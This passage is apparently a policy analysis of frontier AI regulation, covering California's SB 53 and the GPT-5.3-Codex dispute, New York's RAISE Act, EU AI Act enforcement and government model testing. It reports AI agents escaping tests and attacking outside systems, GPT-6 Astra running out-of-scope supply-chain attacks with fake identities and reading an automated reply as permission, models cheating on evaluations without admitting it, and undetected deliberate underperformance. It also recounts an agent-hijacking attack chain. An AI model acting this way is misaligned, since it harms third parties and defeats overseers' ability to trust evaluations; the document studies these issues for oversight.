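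A company whose framework is too vague could be accused of not complying with the Act. But the Act only requires the company to describe how it approaches each subject, so a general description might be enough.

A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. The Act doesn't require advance notice, so a company could arguably relax a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change three weeks later. A court might rule that the old version applied until the company published the new one, but the Act doesn't settle this.

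If a developer puts stricter promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does, the law doesn't require it to follow them. But the law's ban on misleading statements still covers anything the developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, the High rating required additional safeguards.

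OpenAI introduced several safeguards, mainly to stop people from misusing the model. According to its *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing credentials. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at hacking.

The Midas Project's complaint concerned a different danger, that the model itself might misbehave. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework also requires safeguards against this for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. A filter that catches a user trying to steal passwords wouldn't necessarily catch a model doing any of these things. The Midas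 Project found no sign that OpenAI had put the required safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It had written in its system card that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not need the safeguards. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the system card was meant to clarify it.

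The critics thought the High rating alone triggered the duty, while OpenAI thought a second condition also had to be met. Even if OpenAI's interpretation was correct, the company still had to show that the model didn't meet that condition.

OpenAI's evidence on that point was limited because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to ask for more than substitute tests, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

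OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It lacked definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but applied that rating as a precaution. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but in that case it assumed the model was not autonomous enough to trigger a set of safeguards.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode among the bill's sponsors, so Calvin knows the law well but also has a stake in its enforcement. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law required so little of OpenAI. He pointed out that a company could adopt any plan it liked and change it when necessary, so long as it didn't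 violate the plan or lie about it.

### How SB 53 would apply

The attorney general could have brought either of two cases. One would be that OpenAI failed to follow its framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so an honest misreading of the framework would not excuse this breach. A court would have to decide what the framework required. When the wording of a contract is unclear, courts often interpret it against the party that wrote it. That would favour the critics, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether courts should treat a safety framework the same way.

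The other case would be that OpenAI misled the public when it told Nolan it was confident it was complying with the law. This would be harder to win, because if OpenAI sincerely believed its interpretation and that interpretation was reasonable, the exception would protect the statement even if it turned out to be wrong.

OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and justify the change if it used the system card to change the framework in a material way, but not if the card only explained what the framework had always meant. The Act doesn't define a material modification, so a company could narrow one of its rules, call this a clarification and publish it on the day it releases the model.

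OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but its defence that the framework was ambiguous is weak. OpenAI wrote the framework, had months to clarify it before the law took effect, and knew before the launch that it would rate the model High. If a company can interpret ambiguous wording in its own favour on the day of release, the duty to follow its framework will rarely constrain it.

### What the attorney general has done since

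In February the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta later sued OpenAI over a different matter, its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, then filed the lawsuit on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

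The lawsuit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*: one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. Neither is a claim for penalties under SB 53, but some of the alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 prohibits. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

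Under the older laws, Bonta doesn't have to connect the attack to a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He can also ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. But the fines in the lawsuit are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to collect the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single serious violation.

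SB 53 could still become relevant to the attack. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed it, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. Calvin pointed out that the framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. If he is right, OpenAI may have failed to follow its framework while developing the model, which would be a more serious breach than the one alleged in February. The duty under SB 53 covers internal use, so it would apply even though the model was unreleased.

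The investigation has also shown that SB 53 gives the state little access to a company's records. Large developers must keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but the Act gives the state no general right to inspect records. Bonta had to use subpoenas, and he complains that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

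Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's penalties, so much depends on whether his staff can understand such evidence. Bonta's office is building its own expertise through a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

### How New York's law differs

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and forbids them from making false statements about it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own policies allowed it. Hochul's changes removed that prohibition,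 so New York will also rely mainly on standards that companies write for themselves.

New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days after discovery. The shorter deadline is useful if other organisations need to protect themselves, but a developer can delay its start by investigating slowly. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's, but it rises to $3 million for later violations.

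The more important difference may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, where large developers will have to register. SB 53 has no such requirement. The office also gives the state specialist staff to oversee these developers, though neither registration nor the staff will make a vague framework more precise.

### Whether federal law will override the states

The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025. Later that year, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California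 Attorney General's office counted three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, all of which Bonta had opposed.

In September 2026, Bonta joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive bill before Congress had not passed by mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The two companies have disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws on frontier safety.

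SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can let developers meet federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Congress doesn't have to meet that standard. It could replace the state's duties with weaker ones or cancel them altogether. The effect on California would depend on the wording of the federal law. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for frontier AI, Bonta could no longer enforce SB 53 but could still use the general laws under which he has sued OpenAI.

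## The EU code of practice and the AI Office's first demands for information

The European Commission can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and can fine a company that gives a misleading answer. By contrast, California's attorney general had to open an investigation and serve a subpoena to get documents from OpenAI. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026 and used it within the month. In October it sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models in testing.

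### What the Act requires

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and to inform businesses that build products on the model of its capabilities and limits. The company must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a developer that releases a model under an open licence may be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary.

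Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The threshold is 10²⁵ calculations in training, a tenth of California's. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the Commission, test the model for weaknesses and misuse, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the buildings and machines that house it. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

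The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Unlike California's law, the AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, so it is harder for a developer to argue that a risk was too small to count.

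These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office planned to help companies comply and had no power to fine them. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to EU Reporter (2025). A regulator therefore has to know when a model went on sale as well as who made it. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

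### What the code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice adds detail to the duty to "assess and mitigate" risks, which doesn't specify which tests a company should run or when to stop. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

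Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which EU Reporter says gives them a lighter burden and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

The safety chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office documents similar to those that companies already published voluntarily. Each signatory writes a safety framework that sets out levels of risk, the safeguards for each level and how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and gives the office an unredacted copy. When it releases a model, it also sends the office a model report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Unlike a system card, which is written for the public, a model report may be published only as a summary or not at all.

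Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or they searched early enough and found none. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can test the most capable models.

Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As in California, the deadline is counted only from when the company learns of the incident. After a serious incident, a signatory must reassess the risks and, if they are no longer acceptable, add safeguards.

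A company still chooses many of its own thresholds under the code, but the Commission can argue that its framework is too weak to satisfy Article 55. A vague framework is therefore less useful as a defence in the EU than in California, where SB 53 sets no standard for how strict a framework must be.

### Who signed

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules overreach.

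Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. A voluntary code can go beyond the law, and a company that thinks it goes too far can reasonably decline to sign. But Meta still has to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and without signing the code it has less certainty about what the Commission will accept.

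Signing the code is weak evidence that a company is careful. xAI signed the safety chapter, but when the Future of Life Institute reviewed its thresholds, crossing them still had no set consequences for a release. The code is more useful to a regulator as a list of specific promises to check.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission has several powers, which become more intrusive as a case develops.

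| Step | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance | Must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts; ask for access, including to source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
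| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell the company to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For orders to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently and had a chance to respond |

Before making a formal request, the AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Not every step is required. For example, the Commission could fine a company for breaking the Act without testing its model. But *Article 92* lets it test a model for compliance only if the information from its earlier requests was insufficient. An inadequate answer to a request can therefore lead the Commission to demand access to the model.

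Companies have to answer requests for information about their general-purpose models. Under *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested". The company's lawyers can write the reply, but the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

The AI Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information", which has caused some confusion, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act uses similar language for requests about AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model. Mondaq explains that a company can ignore a simple request about one of those systems, although the Commission can still fine it for a misleading reply. A company doesn't have the option to ignore a request about a model under Article 91.

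The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to answer or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A company that stays silent would probably get a second chance, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can respond to silence with another request, and that the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one. Article 101 doesn't provide a similar second chance for a company whose first answer was misleading.

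The word "incomplete" matters because a company can mislead without writing anything false. Suppose the Commission asks for all incidents in which a model left its test environment, and a company describes three of the five it knows about. The company could be fined even if every sentence in its reply were true. If instead it had not known about the other two after carefully searching its records, it would have a good defence, because the fine requires intent or negligence.

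The provision on misleading information seems to cover a company's replies to the Commission's requests, not its public statements. If a company copied a misleading paragraph from its blog into a reply, it could then be fined for that paragraph under Article 101. A formal request therefore makes it riskier for a company to repeat its public account without checking it.

### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday, 24 August 2026. That date comes from Mätzler, who represents model providers in their dealings with the office. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, also told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that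 week.

Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen wanted to know how they stopped people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. In October she added that the security questions included whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

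Other requests, about copyright, went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered the AI Office's informal questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received these copyright requests. Borak gives the same figure for all the requests combined, and Arab48 gives it for the questions about safety and security. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to explain their safety measures.

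Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not get a safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but a company may face less risk for a misleading answer given informally than for one given in response to a formal request. The Commission may therefore need to repeat its most important questions formally, even to companies with which it has a good relationship.

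By October the Commission was citing the information AI companies had handed over in response to its requests as evidence that its rules worked. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies revealed anything they had not already published. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the copyright requests a necessary first step but wrote that requests alone would not enforce the Act.

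### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents got into other organisations' computer systems. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin repeated the report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) but noted that her publication had not verified it. The Commission later confirmed that it had sent requests to both companies and received replies, but it has not publicly confirmed why it found the earlier documents inadequate.

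The Commission asked for more details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The same article says that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

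These questions are more useful than a general request to describe safety measures, because the Commission can check some of the answers against other evidence. For instance, a hacked European company's logs might contain evidence of an intrusion that the developer left out of its reply, which would give the Commission reason to doubt the rest of it.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings when some news reports in October described the requests as an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

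The timing of the incidents could complicate a case. They came to light in July, before the Commission could fine model developers, although the developers' duties had applied since August 2025. A company could argue that a fine for its earlier conduct would be retroactive. That argument would not help the company if its November reply was misleading, because the Commission had its full powers by then.

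### Does the Act cover models in testing?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", as SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces it. On a plain reading, a model that a company is testing before release is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so Articles 53 and 55 don't apply to it. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that this leaves Europeans unprotected during testing.

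In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as product legislation, which regulates what companies sell. Such laws fit awkwardly with an unreleased model that attacks a real website, because the harm occurs before there is any product. Gori saw no clear consensus on how far the AI Office's powers extend to such models.

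The Commission denies that there is a gap, but it has explained its position in different ways. In September it told Soares that a developer's duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October Regnier said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a developer lost control of a model and this affected the EU's internal market. Another official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

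These statements are compatible if the duties apply throughout a model's life and the Commission chooses to enforce them only after something goes wrong. That would let companies do ordinary research without interference. But the exclusion depends only on whether the model is on the market. If an unreleased model falls outside the Act, it is hard to see how hacking a European company would bring it inside.

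The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the Act covered nothing before release, the reference to development would have little purpose. A company could reply that it doesn't have to deal with those risks until it releases the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin takes a similar view of the timing. On that view, a company that abandoned a dangerous model before release might never have had to assess its risks under Article 55.

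The exclusion also offers little protection to a company testing a model it already sells, since that model is on the market. The Commission may therefore have a stronger case over some of the models involved in the incidents than over others. The attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so it is a harder case than the official's example suggests.

The Commission already seems to treat some tests as within the Act's scope. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act after OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. If the exclusion covered all testing, OpenAI would not have had to file that report. But the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether the Commission's interpretation of its own powers is right.

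Even if the Commission wins that argument, some of its remedies, such as recalling a model, don't suit models that haven't been released. Pandit pointed out that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators should be able to restrict a model's access to the internet until the company has fixed the problem. Unlike a sales ban, which would mainly punish the company for the last escape, this would reduce the risk of another.

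### How much a fine could deter

The Commission could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion up to 3% of that, or €1.2 billion. California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, whatever the company's size. If a euro and a dollar are worth about the same, the state would have to prove around 1,200 violations to reach the EU's maximum for this company.

If the chance of detection is one in ten, as in the earlier example, the EU's maximum penalty would deter a lie worth up to €120 million to the company, while California's would deter one worth up to $100,000.

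The EU's €15 million alternative matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less than €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, so a developer with a powerful model but few sales cannot treat the fine as trivial.

The maximum is a poor guide to what a company would pay. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission detected one lie in ten, fined a quarter of the companies it caught and set each fine at a tenth of the maximum, the company with a €40 billion turnover would expect to lose 0.1 × 0.25 × €120 million, or €3 million, by lying. That is 30 times its expected loss from California's maximum fine with the same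 chance of detection, but it could still be less than the value of an early product launch.

For a model already on sale, the power to withdraw it may be a stronger deterrent than a fine. If the same company earned a fifth of its revenue, €8 billion a year, from selling the model in the EU, a two-month withdrawal would cost it about €1.3 billion in revenue, more than the largest possible fine.

Companies also have to believe that the Commission will use these powers. President Trump has accused the EU of targeting American firms, and after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, he complained that it was "robbing" them. That fine suggests the Commission is willing to risk American anger. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months after gaining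 its powers, the Commission had announced no fines or formal proceedings against a model developer under the Act.

The AI Office may also struggle to detect when companies lie to it. It had about 125 staff in October, according to The New Indian Express. In June, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the number working on AI safety at 40. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can help, including the Commission's scientific panel of 60, but they too depend on the information companies provide.

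The office can now also get information through a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers and a separate channel for businesses that build on the developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee who knows that her company left an incident out of its reply could report the omission through the tool, whereas another request to the company might never reveal it.

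## Government testing of models before release

The European Commission can test a model itself under the AI Act, but CAISI in the United States and the UK's AISI have been testing models for longer, often before release. Their staff run the model and record what it does, so they don't have to rely on the company's description of it. They need the company to give them access, though, and neither institute can stop a release if a model does badly in testing. In June 2026, however, the US government used its powers over exports to take a model off the market.

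### What the institutes get to see

CAISI tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI reached theirs in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Meta was not among these five companies.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after a model's release, including in classified settings. By the time of that announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

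Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a public chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers block others. A tester who gets a refusal learns that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it.

UK AISI also has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The UK government says that the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, and that companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards.

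OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

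OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, since the flaws endangered its own customers and it could fix them without withdrawing the product. A voluntary agreement would face a harder test if officials found a problem that a company could address only by delaying a launch. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) noted that officials were not blocking releases, although their reviews could influence how and when models came out.

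The public may never hear about a bad result. The earlier American agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) wrote that the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

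UK AISI publishes more, including evaluations of named OpenAI and Anthropic models on its blog. In July 2026 the blog also carried a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so the institutes did not need its developer's permission to test it. But testing that starts after a model is available for download is too late to affect its release.

### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

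Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack targets that its instructions did not allow. It published its findings on 28 September. The institute had a particular reason to test for this because, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, agents in one of its own tests had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

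Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the new test, which took place entirely inside a simulation. The model had a security task with a limited set of permitted targets, and the simulation also included other internet targets. AISI counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people then install. It ran the tests without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity.

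GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. Of the two older models that AISI tested, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

AISI also tried clearer instructions that limited the model to a list of local targets, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

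OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases this claim partly on a test that OpenAI developed after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text, and planted a second piece in the surrounding test equipment. A well-behaved model should leave the planted text alone, however often it fails at the real problem. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Sol's rate as 48% and Astra's as zero.

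| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking planted targets during very hard hacking problems | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access barrier at work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Completing a supply-chain attack outside the permitted scope | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both testers could be right because they gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, although it says it did not train Astra on situations built to match this test. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone but not other people's software.

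OpenAI disclosed some limits of its evidence. It wrote that a zero rate did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and it expanded its discussion of the limitations on 9 September, before AISI published. It also had broader evidence for its claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The claim could therefore be true of most office work but false of the situation that AISI simulated. Someone deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised on a security task would need to know about both results.

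### What a test result can establish

Completing an attack in a test shows that a model can do so under the test's conditions. The hardest hacking test so far from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

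The test conditions favoured the model. AISI had disabled its safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the model an easier starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported a warning from Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI also thought the models could probably do more than it had seen, for instance with a larger budget or a person guiding them.

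Cheating can also make models look more capable than they are. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who sees only that a model reached the goal may credit it with a skill it didn't use.

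AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September test, since Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were not real. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might behave well if it suspects it is being watched, or attack if it concludes that nobody will get hurt. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't mean Astra underperforms unprompted.

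Rare behaviour is difficult to catch even if a model behaves the same way in testing as after release. If a model attacks outsiders in 1% of runs, an evaluator who runs it 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no attack (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). In a million similar runs without effective safeguards, it would attack about 10,000 times.

Testing a model doesn't replace an audit, because a test cannot show whether the company followed its safety framework or reported its last incident on time. Government testers can still check specific claims a company makes about its model, but only if the company gives them the model and somebody publishes the result. AISI's results, for example, allow people to check OpenAI's claims about scope.

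### The American review and the Fable shutdown

A government alarmed by test results has to persuade the company to act or find a legal power to force it to. The Trump administration tried both in 2026.

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the White House asked it not to give more organisations access to the model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no set threshold for deciding when to try. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, some officials in early May wanted the government to get new models first, but without the power to stop their release. The companies were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures.

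President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but pulled back, worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 2 June he signed a similar order with a review period of up to 30 days, down from 90 (R&D World, 2026). The same article cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than the time between one model and the next.

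The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps select.

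The government could see a model earlier than 30 days before public release, the timing some press reports give, because a company might give the model to trusted partners weeks before the public.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service identified other possible gaps, such as that major developers could decline to take part or that the review could be too short to find the risks.

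The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos, and the administration feared that foreign adversaries might use it to attack American companies and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Export controls normally restrict what foreigners can obtain, but Anthropic's American customers also lost access. According to De Mooy, the shutdown lasted nineteen days and businesses relying on the models had no warning.

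On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

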